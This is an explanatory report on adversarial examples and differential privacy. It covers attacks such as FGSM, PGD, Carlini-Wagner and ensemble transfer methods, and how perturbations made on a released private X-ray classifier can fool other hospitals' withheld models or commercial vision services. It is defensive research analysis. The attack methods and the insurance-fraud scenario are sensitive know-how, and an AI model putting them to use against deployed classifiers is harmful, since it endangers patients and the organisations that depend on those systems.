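# Transfer of adversarial examples between models and the release of privately trained weights

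## Adversarial examples, differential privacy and two kinds of private model

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model makes a mistake on it. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a trained model can depend on any single record in its training data. For years researchers mostly studied adversarial examples as a matter of model security and differential privacy as a separate matter of data confidentiality. Both matter when an organisation considers publishing the weights of a model trained on sensitive records, which are the numbers learned in training that determine the model's outputs.

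A hospital that has used differential privacy to train a classifier on its patients' chest X-rays might want to publish the weights so that others can use them. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, built such a classifier from 193,311 X-rays of 45,016 patients at the university hospital in Aachen, using 153,502 images for training and the other 39,809 for testing. It detected eight findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random image with the finding above a random image without it. The score was 89.71% with ordinary training, 87.36% with a moderate privacy guarantee and 83.13% with a very strict one. A private classifier of this kind is therefore good enough that a hospital might plausibly want to share it.

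Someone with the published weights could try to learn about the patients, either by finding out whether a particular X-ray was in the training set (membership inference) or by recovering what a training image looked like (reconstruction). Someone else might want to make a classifier misread an image, for instance so that an X-ray of a healthy lung supports an insurance claim. The target could be the published classifier or a different hospital's classifier whose weights nobody outside that hospital has, because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another.

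Differential privacy addresses only the first person, and medical research on it has mostly had the same focus. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, reviewed 74 studies, and every attack in their table of attack evaluations targets the training data or the people in it. But manipulated inputs can also fool X-ray classifiers. A table in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* lists attacks on medical images, most of them X-rays, and several reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero. Keeping the patient data secret does not prevent such attacks. In the experiments in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, perturbations made from ordinary photographs, without the medical images used in training, fooled chest X-ray classifiers.

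### Measuring a small change

Let f be a classifier, x an input and p a perturbation of the same dimensions. Then x + p is an adversarial example if f(x + p) differs from f(x) and the size of p, ‖p‖, is at most γ. Most papers on attacks write ε for this bound, but the privacy literature uses ε for something unrelated, so this report uses γ, as Bu and Zhang (2022) do in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*.

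The size of p depends on the norm, that is, on the rule for measuring it. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, the ordinary length of a vector. Take an X-ray of 512 × 512 pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white) in 255 steps:

| Change to the image | l∞ norm | l2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel moves by one brightness step | 0.004 | 2.0 |
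| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 |

The single flipped pixel is by far the larger change in the l∞ norm but the smaller one in the l2 norm. A value of γ therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing the norm, and values in different norms cannot be compared directly. For example, on a handwritten digit of 28 × 28 pixels, a shift of 0.3 in every pixel has an l∞ norm of 0.3 and an l2 norm of 8.4.

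Tiny changes can matter because their effects add up across many pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that even a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, is vulnerable if the input has enough pixels. When every pixel moves by γ in the direction its weight favours, the total shifts by γ times the number of pixels times the average size of a weight. For the X-ray above, changing every pixel by one brightness step shifts the total as much as turning about a thousand pixels from black to white. Random noise of the same size shifts the total much less, because its contributions mostly cancel.

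Robust accuracy is the usual measure of a model's resistance to adversarial examples. It is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation size. Bu and Zhang define the corresponding ideal quantity, robust error, as the probability that some perturbation of size up to γ leads to a wrong answer. At γ = 0 this is the ordinary error rate. Experiments can only try particular attacks, and a weak attack misses adversarial examples that exist. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, and it depends heavily on the attack used.

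### Four attacks and three kinds of access

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) describes four attacks that recur in experiments on differentially private models.

Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which alters an input in a single step. It computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the input, which shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the loss, and then moves every pixel by γ in the direction that raises it: x′ = x + γ · sign(∇ₓL). On handwritten digits with γ = 0.25, FGSM produced an error rate of 99.9% in a simple linear classifier and 89.4% in a deeper network.

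Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, starting from a point inside the permitted region around the original image. Whenever a step leaves that region, the algorithm moves the image back to the nearest permitted point. PGD should beat FGSM at the same γ against a model with normal gradients.

The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, rather than fixing γ in advance. It minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's squared l2 size and a penalty that falls as a wrong class's score overtakes the others, and it finds the weighting by binary search. The result is the size of the perturbation, so a lower number indicates a weaker model.

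The Boundary Attack instead starts with an image that the model already misclassifies. It moves the image closer to the original by a random walk along the border between right and wrong answers, keeping it misclassified throughout. Boenisch and colleagues ran the attack for 25,000 iterations.

FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner all need gradients, but the Boundary Attack needs only the class that the model outputs. Some models show gradient masking, which means that their gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist near the original inputs. PGD may then fail where the Boundary Attack succeeds, and an evaluator who ran only PGD would wrongly conclude that the model is robust.

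Which attacks are feasible depends on what the attacker has. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's weights and can compute any gradient. In a query attack, the attacker can only submit inputs to the target and see its answers. In a transfer attack, the attacker has the weights of another model, called the source model, uses any method to make an adversarial example on it, and submits that example to the target. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses "blackbox" in its glossary for an attacker who can only observe the target's outputs, and lists transferability separately, as a property of the examples. The distinction between query and transfer attacks matters here because publishing weights affects them differently. Once the hospital publishes its weights, anyone can mount a white-box attack on its classifier or use it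 as a source model to attack other people's models.

### What differential privacy bounds

Take two neighbouring datasets D and D′, identical except that one of them contains a record that the other lacks. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

For the hospital, M is the whole training run and an outcome is a complete set of weights. Let S be all the weights that would lead a snoop to conclude that a certain patient's X-ray was in the training data. Leaving δ aside, the snoop reaches that conclusion at most exp(ε) times as often when the image was there as when it was not. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and the bound grows exponentially with ε. The strictest Aachen model had ε = 0.29, which permits a factor of 1.34. The moderate one had ε = 7.89, which permits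 a factor of about 2,700. In the worst case, if the snoop had a one in ten thousand chance of reaching the conclusion without the image, including it could raise that chance to one in four. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) reports that analysts usually keep ε below 1 for simple database statistics but accept up to about 10 in deep learning, since stricter settings tend to reduce accuracy.

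δ is a small allowance added to the ε bound, normally less than one divided by the number of records. In theory, it permits a procedure that occasionally publishes the entire dataset. Ponomareva and colleagues note that the common mechanisms, including the Gaussian noise used in training, do not fail in this way, because a looser bound still holds when the ε bound fails.

The protection that ε describes depends on what the developers choose to count as a record. In the Aachen X-ray models, a record was one image, although the collection averages more than four images per patient. The stated ε therefore covers a single X-ray, not everything the model may have learned about one patient.

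### One step of DP-SGD

The standard way to obtain such a guarantee for a neural network is DP-SGD, introduced in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016). Ordinary stochastic gradient descent draws a random batch of training examples, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights for each example, and moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite the average gradient. DP-SGD limits how much each example can contribute to that average and adds random noise to the result.

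Suppose a batch holds two X-rays, with gradients of length 5 and 0.5. The clipping norm C is 1 and the noise multiplier σ is 1.3, values that Boenisch and her co-authors also used.

1. Clip. The algorithm shrinks any gradient longer than C to length C and leaves the others alone. The first gradient goes from 5 to 1 and the second stays at 0.5. The unusual X-ray had ten times the pull of the other and now has twice.
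2. Sum. If the two gradients point the same way, their sum has length 1.5; otherwise it is shorter.
3. Add noise. Every coordinate of the sum, one for each weight in the network, receives an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation σC = 1.3.
4. Average and move. The algorithm divides by the batch size, here 2, multiplies by the learning rate, and moves the weights by the result in the opposite direction.

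The noise added at each step is much larger than the combined gradients. The Aachen network has 4.9 million weights, so with σ = 1.3 and C = 1 the noise vector has a length of nearly 2,900, while the clipped gradients of a batch of 128 images add up to a vector of length 128 at most. Training still works because the noise points in a new direction at each step and tends to cancel, whereas the gradients point in related directions and add up.

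A privacy accountant, a procedure that adds up the cost of all the steps, then computes ε. Abadi and colleagues proved that, within a certain range, a run satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

σ ≥ c · q · √(T · log(1/δ)) / ε,

where q is the batch size as a fraction of the dataset, T the number of steps and c a constant. Other things equal, doubling σ halves ε, and four times as many steps double it. In their worked example, with batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, the accountant arrives at ε ≈ 1.26. The best earlier method of accounting gives 9.34 for exactly the same run. The reported ε is thus a proven ceiling on leakage, and better mathematics can lower it without any change to the model.

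Neither the clipping norm C nor the learning rate appears in the formula. One example can shift the sum by at most C, and the noise has scale σC, so their ratio is 1/σ for any C. *Lap2* (2026) likewise describes DP-SGD as multiplying the noise by C after the accounting, which C does not influence. The learning rate only rescales a quantity that is already noisy. As *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains, the TensorFlow Privacy function that finds σ for a desired ε takes δ, the size of the dataset, the batch size and the number of passes over the data, without using C or the learning rate. However, a developer who tries many values of C on the private data and keeps the best has used the data again, and the accounting should include that search. If the settings are fixed in advance, two hospitals can report the same ε after training with very different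 clipping norms and learning rates, and Bu and Zhang found that such models can differ widely in robustness.

### Two meanings of "private"

In everyday speech a private model may be one whose owner keeps the weights secret. In the research literature it is usually one trained with differential privacy, although Ponomareva and colleagues complain that authors also apply the word to models that have merely withstood a few empirical attacks. The hospital's classifier would be private in the technical sense and, once released, public in the everyday one. "Differentially private model" and "withheld model" are safer terms, and the two properties combine freely:

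| | Leakage of training data | Manipulation of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Differentially private, published | Bounded by (ε, δ) | White-box attacks possible; can serve as a source model |
| Differentially private, withheld | Bounded by (ε, δ) | Query and transfer attacks possible |
| Ordinary training, published | No formal bound | White-box attacks possible; can serve as a source model |
| Ordinary training, withheld | No formal bound | Query and transfer attacks possible |

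The middle column depends on the method of training, and the last depends on publication. Differential privacy compares two training runs that differ in one record, while robustness compares two inputs to a finished model. They are easy to confuse because both concern small changes that ought to have small effects. Some defences against adversarial examples apply the mathematics of differential privacy to the pixels of an input, an approach known as certified robustness. Bu and Zhang rightly distinguish this from private training, since it gives the individual training records no guarantee.

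Private training can still change robustness as a side effect. Clipping and noise lead to different weights, and models with different weights misclassify different perturbed inputs, so the hospital's classifier could be easier or harder to fool than an ordinary one. If a neighbouring hospital withholds its own classifier, its risk from the release depends on how often adversarial examples made on the released model also fool the withheld one.

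## How often adversarial examples transfer between image classifiers

Published transfer rates between image classifiers range from below 1% to almost 100%. Much of that variation comes from the choice of models and attack. The rest comes from how researchers count successes and how large a perturbation they allow.

### Counting a transfer

Let f be the source model, g the target model and y the correct label of an input x. An attack uses f to make a perturbation p. The transfer rate is the share of inputs with g(x + p) ≠ y among those that meet three conditions:

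- f(x) = y: the source classifies the original input correctly;
- g(x) = y: the target does too;
- f(x + p) ≠ y: the perturbation fools the source.

If the target model misclassifies the original image, its error on the perturbed version is not evidence that the attack transferred. There is also no adversarial example to transfer if the perturbation doesn't fool the source model.

Dropping a condition can change the result considerably. In an invented example, an evaluator tests 1,000 X-rays. Both classifiers read 700 of them correctly, the target misreads 200, and the source alone misreads the remaining 100. The attack fools the source on 500 of the 700, and 100 of those 500 images also fool the target. The attack fails against the source on the other 200, but 5 of those images fool the target anyway. The target still misreads the 200 images it misread before, and it now also misreads 15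 of the 100 that only the source had misread.

| Images counted (invented numbers) | Target errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right beforehand, source fooled | 100 of 500 | 20% |
| Both models right beforehand, source fooled or not | 105 of 700 | 15% |
| All images | 320 of 1,000 | 32% |

In the last row, 200 of the 320 errors are unrelated to the attack, but the usual way of counting includes them. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and defined success as a wrong label from the target, with no condition on the source or the original image. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) uses the same definition. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, counted every change in the target's predicted label. Their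 measure excludes mistakes the attack leaves unchanged, but it would also count a perturbation that corrected a mistake.

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) avoided most of the problem by using only images that all its models classified correctly. Most other published figures are the target's error rates. These are close to the transfer rate when the target makes few mistakes on unaltered images and the attack almost always fools the source.

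### Early experiments on handwritten digits

The source and target models can differ in their random seed, training data, architecture or learning method. The early experiments examined these differences on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, split the 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained three small networks. Networks A and B had different layer sizes and learned from the first half. Network C had the same layer sizes as A but learned from the second half. For each network, the researchers searched for the smallest perturbations that would fool it. These had a root mean square of about 0.06 per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 in l2 norm. The researchers then enlarged the same perturbations to 0.1, or about 2.8 in l2 norm.

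| Source → target | What differs | Target error, size about 0.06 | Target error, size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | Layer sizes | 26.2% | 98% |
| B → A | Layer sizes | 6.25% | 96% |
| A → C | Training data | 5.9% | 43% |
| C → A | Training data | 8.2% | 27% |
| B → C | Both | 5.1% | 22% |
| C → B | Both | 8.2% | 50% |

The networks misclassified about 2% of the unaltered digits, and random noise of size 0.1 raised that to no more than 2.8%. The smallest perturbations that fooled the source network therefore transferred poorly, but modestly larger ones transferred well. At the larger size, almost all adversarial examples transferred between networks trained on the same images, and between a fifth and a half transferred between networks trained on different images. The neighbouring hospital also trains on different images, those of its own patients, but three tiny digit classifiers are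 weak evidence about X-ray classifiers.

Training with a different random seed offers much less protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks with different seeds and combined them into one classifier. The combined classifier misclassified 87.9% of FGSM examples (γ = 0.25 in the l∞ norm) made on just one of the twelve networks, and 91.1% of those made on all twelve together.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended the comparison to other learning methods. They used neural networks, logistic regression (a simple linear classifier), support vector machines (which place the boundary between classes as far as possible from the training examples), decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers (which compare an image with stored training images). For each method they trained five models, each on a separate set of 10,000 digits.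 Between any two models of the same type, adversarial examples transferred at rates above 94% for logistic regression and at least 49% for neural networks. They transferred less often between models of the other three types.

Transfer between methods was uneven. Of the examples made on logistic regression, 91.43% fooled a support vector machine and 87.42% a decision tree. The neural network was the hardest target, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on the source model. These figures are not a fair comparison of the source models, because the perturbations made on decision trees were on average less than a tenth as large as those made on neural networks, logistic regression and support vector machines.

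### Any wrong answer or a chosen one

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must make it give a wrong class that the attacker chose. Liu and colleagues compared the two on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They downloaded five networks: three ResNets (with 50, 101 and 152 layers), VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They picked 100 photographs that all five classified correctly and gave each a target class far in meaning from its true class.

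Untargeted examples made on one network fooled another in 61% to 95% of cases. Examples did not clearly transfer better between similar architectures. Those made on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 in 83% of cases, compared with 82% and 79% for those made on the two larger ResNets. But these perturbations were large, with a root mean square of about 23 brightness steps out of 255. Perturbations below 2 steps still fooled the network they were made on but transferred poorly.

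Targeted examples always fooled the network they were made on, but the other networks gave the chosen class in only 0% to 4% of cases. Liu and colleagues then attacked four networks at once, by searching for a perturbation that worked on the weighted average of their outputs, and tested the result on the fifth. Targeted transfer rose to between 11% and 46%, with perturbations of about 30 steps. The untargeted version fooled the fifth network in 94% to 100% of cases, with perturbations of about 17 steps.

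Goodfellow and colleagues had found that models often make the same mistake. When a linear classifier and a deeper network both misread a digit perturbed to fool the deeper one, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. This is compatible with the low transfer rates for targeted examples on ImageNet. An untargeted example moves toward whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, which may be the same for both models. Liu and colleagues chose distant target classes, and ImageNet had 1,000 classes instead of ten.

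*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) points out that targeted and untargeted attacks are the same for a model that answers a yes-or-no question, because only one wrong answer exists. Making a classifier report fluid around a healthy lung is therefore an untargeted problem, as long as the other findings in the report do not matter.

### Convolutional networks, transformers and stronger attacks

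The networks in Liu's experiment were all convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and compute relations between them. Wang and colleagues made adversarial examples on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and tested them on both kinds of classifier. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and allowed every pixel to change by up to 16 brightness steps (γ = 16/255 in the l∞ norm). The table gives each model's percentage error rate under six of their attacks. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional, and ViT and Swin are transformers.

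| Attack made on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| FGSM repeated in ten small steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| The same with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| Momentum and random resizing | 98.7 | 71.0 | 57.1 | 27.5 | 45.3 |
| MEF | 99.3 | 95.3 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 88.3 |
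| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.3 |

The transformers were much harder to fool than the convolutional networks with a simple attack, but only slightly harder with the strongest attack, which made even ViT misclassify nine images in ten. A different architecture therefore gives a withheld model little protection against an attacker who uses current methods and perturbations of this size.

The top row also shows the problem with ignoring whether the attack fooled the source model. Wang and colleagues made the one-step FGSM examples on ResNet-50, but the examples caused more errors on VGG-16. Some of VGG-16's errors must therefore come from images that did not fool ResNet-50.

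Repeating FGSM made it succeed almost every time against the source model but less often against every other model in the table. Wang and colleagues describe this as overfitting, because the attack exploits peculiarities of the source model that other models do not share. Most techniques for increasing transfer try to prevent this overfitting.

Momentum is the simplest. At each step the attack computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the image, scales it to a standard length and adds it to a running total m:

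m ← μ · m + g / ‖g‖₁

μ sets how much of the old total to keep, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g. The image then moves a small step in the direction given by the signs of m. Because m combines many gradients, one unusual gradient affects the image's path less.

With input variation, the attacker instead computes gradients on copies of the image that have been randomly resized, shifted, rescaled or mixed with other pictures, so the perturbation cannot depend on the exact position of a few pixels. OPS, the strongest attack in the table, combines such transformations with random perturbations of the image. MEF similarly looks for a perturbation whose neighbours also fool the source model, on the idea that a slightly different model is then likely to be fooled by it too.

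Using several source models, as Liu and colleagues did, forces the perturbation to work on more than one model. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) reports that adding another convolutional network to a group of three sources improved the attack on convolutional targets, and adding a transformer improved it on transformers. A publisher who releases one more classifier therefore gives attackers another source to combine with others, and it helps them most against targets of a similar kind.

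### Targets with robust training

Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data, substantially reduces transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues already found this on handwritten digits. An adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of FGSM examples made using an ordinary network, while the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of those made using the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network misclassified only 17.9% of the FGSM examples made using its own weights. An attacker who has the target's weights should do at least as well as one who lacks them, so the white-box FGSM test must have missed some adversarial examples.

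On ImageNet, Djilani and colleagues tested 13 attacks that work without the target's weights, with a perturbation limit of γ = 4/255. LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, uses many variations of the source model's weights. Its success rate fell from 87.39% to 2.17% when the target was a robust model published in 2020. An older form of robust training may therefore be the best defence against transfer attacks for a model whose weights are withheld, at least when perturbations are small.

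Attackers can recover some of the loss by using robust source models, which in the same experiments raised success against robust targets by an average of 6.49 percentage points. The gain was larger for BASES, an attack that combines several source models and also queries the target. Its success rate against the most robust models rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. Djilani and colleagues conclude that publishing a robust model can help people attack other robust models. Absolute success rates remained low, but the results show that the way a source model was trained can make it useful to an attacker, apart from its architecture.

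In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the adversarially trained target misclassified about 40% of the perturbed images even under weak attacks. The error rate hardly depended on the attack. It was 39.7% for repeated FGSM, 40.6% with momentum and 47.6% for MEF, although MEF was more than twice as effective as momentum against Inception-v3. The model probably gets many of the 1,000 images wrong without any attack. If so, repeated FGSM caused almost no additional errors, and even OPS, at 60.9%, added only about 20 points. The benchmark result does not contradict the 2.17% of Djilani and colleagues, which comes from a different model, a perturbation limit a quarter as large and a measure that leaves out mistakes the attack did not change.

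### Perturbation sizes and weak baselines

Published transfer rates are hard to compare, most often because the experiments used different perturbation sizes. In the digit experiment, increasing the perturbation size from 0.06 to 0.1 raised the error of a network trained on other data from 5.9% to 43%, although the models and the direction of the perturbation stayed the same. Djilani and colleagues reviewed the experiments behind ten theories of transfer and found that some used l∞ limits from 2/255 to 16/255, while others limited the l2 norm or the number of altered pixels. A high rate at 16/255 may be a poor guide to the risk for a hospital that would notice changes above 4/255.

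Petrov and Hospedales (2019) proposed a partial remedy in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They compared FGSM, an iterative version of it and the Carlini-Wagner attack, cut all the perturbations to fit an l∞ limit, and also reported how similar the altered images looked to the originals. These steps are especially important for the Carlini-Wagner attack because it produces minimal perturbations, which Szegedy's results suggest transfer badly.

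Comparisons with weak or outdated attacks make new methods look better than they are. When Wang and colleagues ran gradient-based attacks under identical settings, several newer ones failed to beat an older method, VMI-FGSM, which adjusts each gradient using the gradients at nearby points. VMI-FGSM had an average success rate of 52.7% over thirteen models, while the later AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. Papers that propose input variation often compare it only with gradient-based attacks, which are usually weaker, instead of with earlier forms of input variation. The benchmark's averages also include the source model itself, and without it the average for VMI-FGSM drops to 48.8%.

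### Classifiers that the attacker knows little about

Benchmarks usually give the attacker more knowledge than a real attacker would have. The ordinary source and target models in these tests have typically been trained on the same photographs to recognize the same 1,000 classes. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) argues that the popular way of evaluating transfer makes an assumption that conflicts with the premise that the attacker doesn't know the target, and proposes tests that use no prior knowledge.

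Commercial image services are a harder test of transfer. Liu and colleagues sent adversarial photographs to Clarifai.com, whose architecture, training data and labels differed from theirs or were unknown to them. They built their source models without querying the service. Clarifai.com gave labels unrelated to the picture for 57% of the targeted examples made on VGG-16 alone, and labels close to the chosen class for 2%. For examples made on four networks, the figures were 76% and 18%. The researchers had to judge the results by eye because the service used its own set of labels.

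The same kind of attack still works on recent services. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) compares six attacks on the image recognition services of Google, Alibaba and Baidu, and its own method, which combines several source models, did best. An attack succeeded only if the true label was missing from the service's top five answers, which is stricter than requiring a wrong first answer. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* also shows that combinations of small image classifiers can fool Google Cloud Vision, so an attacker does not need a source model as large or as capable as the target.

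Transfer is more reliable when the attacker can see the target's answers. Papernot and colleagues uploaded the digit data to automated training services run by Amazon and Google, then treated the resulting classifiers as unknown. They had the target label 100 digits, trained a source model on those labels and used it to choose new, slightly altered digits to submit. After 800 queries, examples made on a logistic regression source with γ = 0.3 gave an error rate of 96.19% on Amazon's classifier and 88.94% on Google's. Amazon's classifier misclassified almost 8% of unaltered digits. It also turned out to use logistic regression, which probably helped the examples transfer.

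This procedure combines a query attack with a transfer attack, so its results overstate what an attacker could do with another hospital's weights alone. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) explains that an attacker who trains a source model on separate data depends partly on luck, while one who trains it to imitate the target can improve the odds of transfer by making the imitation more accurate. If the neighbouring hospital lets outsiders submit images and see the answers, an attacker could therefore start with the released classifier and adjust it to match the withheld one.

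## Why models with different weights make the same mistakes

A perturbation computed from the released classifier can affect the neighbouring hospital's classifier even though the two have no weights in common. A few lines of arithmetic explain this for linear models. Researchers have extended that arithmetic to neural networks and proposed several reasons why separately trained models end up so similar.

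### Two linear models

A linear model with weights w and offset b gives an input x the score w · x + b. A positive score means one class (y = +1) and a negative score means the other (y = −1). The margin is the score times the true class y. It is positive when the model is right, and the model's answer changes when the margin falls below zero.

Take two such models, A and B, and an input of class +1. An attacker who has A's weights and can change every pixel by up to γ does the most damage to A with p = −γ · sign(w_A), which is FGSM for a linear model. The same perturbation changes B's margin by

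w_B · p = −γ · w_B · sign(w_A).

For an input of class −1 the perturbation reverses, and the margin changes by the same amount.

Let w_A = (2, −1, 0.5), w_B = (1, −1, −0.5) and γ = 0.1. The signs of A's weights are (1, −1, 1), so an attack based on them changes B's margin by −0.1 × (1 + 1 − 0.5) = −0.15. The first two weights have the same signs in both models, so changing those pixels lowers B's margin, but the third has opposite signs, so changing that pixel raises it. An attacker using B's own weights would lower the margin with all three pixels, for a total drop of 0.1 × (1 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.25.

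| B's margin before the attack | After the transfer attack | After the white-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | −0.03 (wrong) | −0.13 (wrong) |
| 0.20 | 0.05 (right) | −0.05 (wrong) |
| 0.30 | 0.15 (right) | 0.05 (right) |

Transfer is stronger from B to A than from A to B. A perturbation made on B lowers A's margin by 0.25, which is 71% of the 0.35 that a white-box attack on A achieves. The corresponding share from A to B is 60%.

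An attack can transfer between models that agree only weakly if the input has many pixels. Suppose two linear models read X-rays of 512 × 512 pixels, all their weights are equally large, and the weights have the same sign in both models for only 60% of the pixels. The changes to the other 40% shift the target's score in the wrong direction, so the transfer attack has a fifth of the effect of a white-box attack, which uses the target's own weights. Changing every pixel by one brightness step would still shift the target's score as much as turning about 200 pixels from black to white. If the signs agreed only by chance, the perturbation would have no more effect than random noise.

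Models trained for the same task agree more often than they would by chance because they learn their weights from similar data. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* illustrates this with two logistic regression models trained on different subsets of handwritten 3s and 7s. The two models learned similar weights, so they have similar adversarial examples.

### Gradients in place of weights

A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, but the gradient of its loss with respect to the image can take the weights' place. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, used these gradients to extend the linear argument. Let g_S be the source's gradient at some image and g_T the target's. A small perturbation p raises the target's loss by about p · g_T. Under an l2 limit, the best small perturbation against the source is γ · g_S / ‖g_S‖, and it raises the target's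 loss by about

γ · ‖g_T‖ · R, where R = (g_S · g_T) / (‖g_S‖ · ‖g_T‖).

R is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, as in a white-box attack, and 0 if they are at right angles. For models A and B above, R is 0.80, so a transfer attack in the l2 norm has 80% of the white-box effect.

The formula contains two of the three factors that Demontis and colleagues identified. The size of the target's gradient, ‖g_T‖, limits what any small perturbation can do, and the alignment R is the share of that limit that a transfer attack reaches. The third factor is the variability of the source's loss, meaning how much it would change if the source were retrained on a new sample of the same kind of data. An attacker searches for a perturbation that makes the source's loss high. If that loss is highly variable, the perturbation may exploit a quirk of one training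 set that the target does not share.

The experiments used handwritten 8s and 9s, with 5,900 digits for training the target model, another 5,900 for training the source model on which attacks were computed, and 1,000 for testing. Everything was repeated ten times. For each learning method, the experiments compared a weakly regularised model with a strongly regularised one. Regularisation restrains training, for example by penalising large weights, and produces smoother models. The strongly regularised models had smaller gradients and were harder to fool with attacks computed from their own weights. Attacks computed on them also transferred better on average. Transfer attacks came closer to the error rate of white-box attacks, which are computed on the target itself, when the source and target gradients were better aligned. Training the source on only a fifth of its data made little difference.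 The main findings also held for detectors of malicious Android apps, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to an app.

Two of the three factors allow comparisons only between models that use the same learning method. The weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients of all the digit classifiers but was not the easiest to fool. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, have no gradients, yet small perturbations made using other models fooled them on digits. One tree classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

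The neighbouring hospital can compute R because it has its own weights and can download the released ones, but an attacker who lacks the target's weights cannot. The hospital would still have to consider the size of its own model's gradients, since even a well-aligned attack does little to a model whose loss barely responds to small changes to its input.

If this account is right, adversarial examples should transfer between well-aligned models but not between unaligned ones. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) measured something close to alignment, the similarity between the regions of an input to which two classifiers are sensitive. This similarity was consistently positive between adversarially trained classifiers, even with different architectures, and PGD examples transferred between them about as well as those made with the more elaborate OPS attack. In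 pairs that included an ordinary classifier, the similarity was near zero and transfer was weak.

That fits the prediction, but OPS transferred very well between ordinary classifiers with large perturbations in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. A low similarity score therefore doesn't rule out transfer. The formula describes one small step from the original image, and OPS may find shared weaknesses that a single gradient does not reveal.

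### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that separately trained networks have aligned gradients because of the data. Images contain patterns that predict the correct label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Different models learn the same patterns, so a perturbation that reverses them fools all the models.

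The paper defines a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y = ±1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive even when an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation for every input. Otherwise, it is non-robust.

They also analysed a simple case in which the two classes form Gaussian clouds with different means. If the measurements are independent, the best classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. In an invented example, a classifier for X-rays uses a broad shadow and a faint texture:

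| Measurement | Mean in the two classes | Standard deviation | Weight | Effect of a 0.1 change on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad shadow | ±1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Faint texture | ±0.05 | 0.05 | 20 | 2.0 |

Either measurement alone would give the right answer about 84% of the time, so training for accuracy doesn't favour the shadow over the texture. A typical image of class +1 has a score of 2, half of it from each measurement. An attack with γ = 0.1 lowers the score by 2.1, almost entirely through the texture, and changes the answer. Another hospital that trained on enough similar patients would get nearly the same weights, so the same perturbation would fool its classifier.

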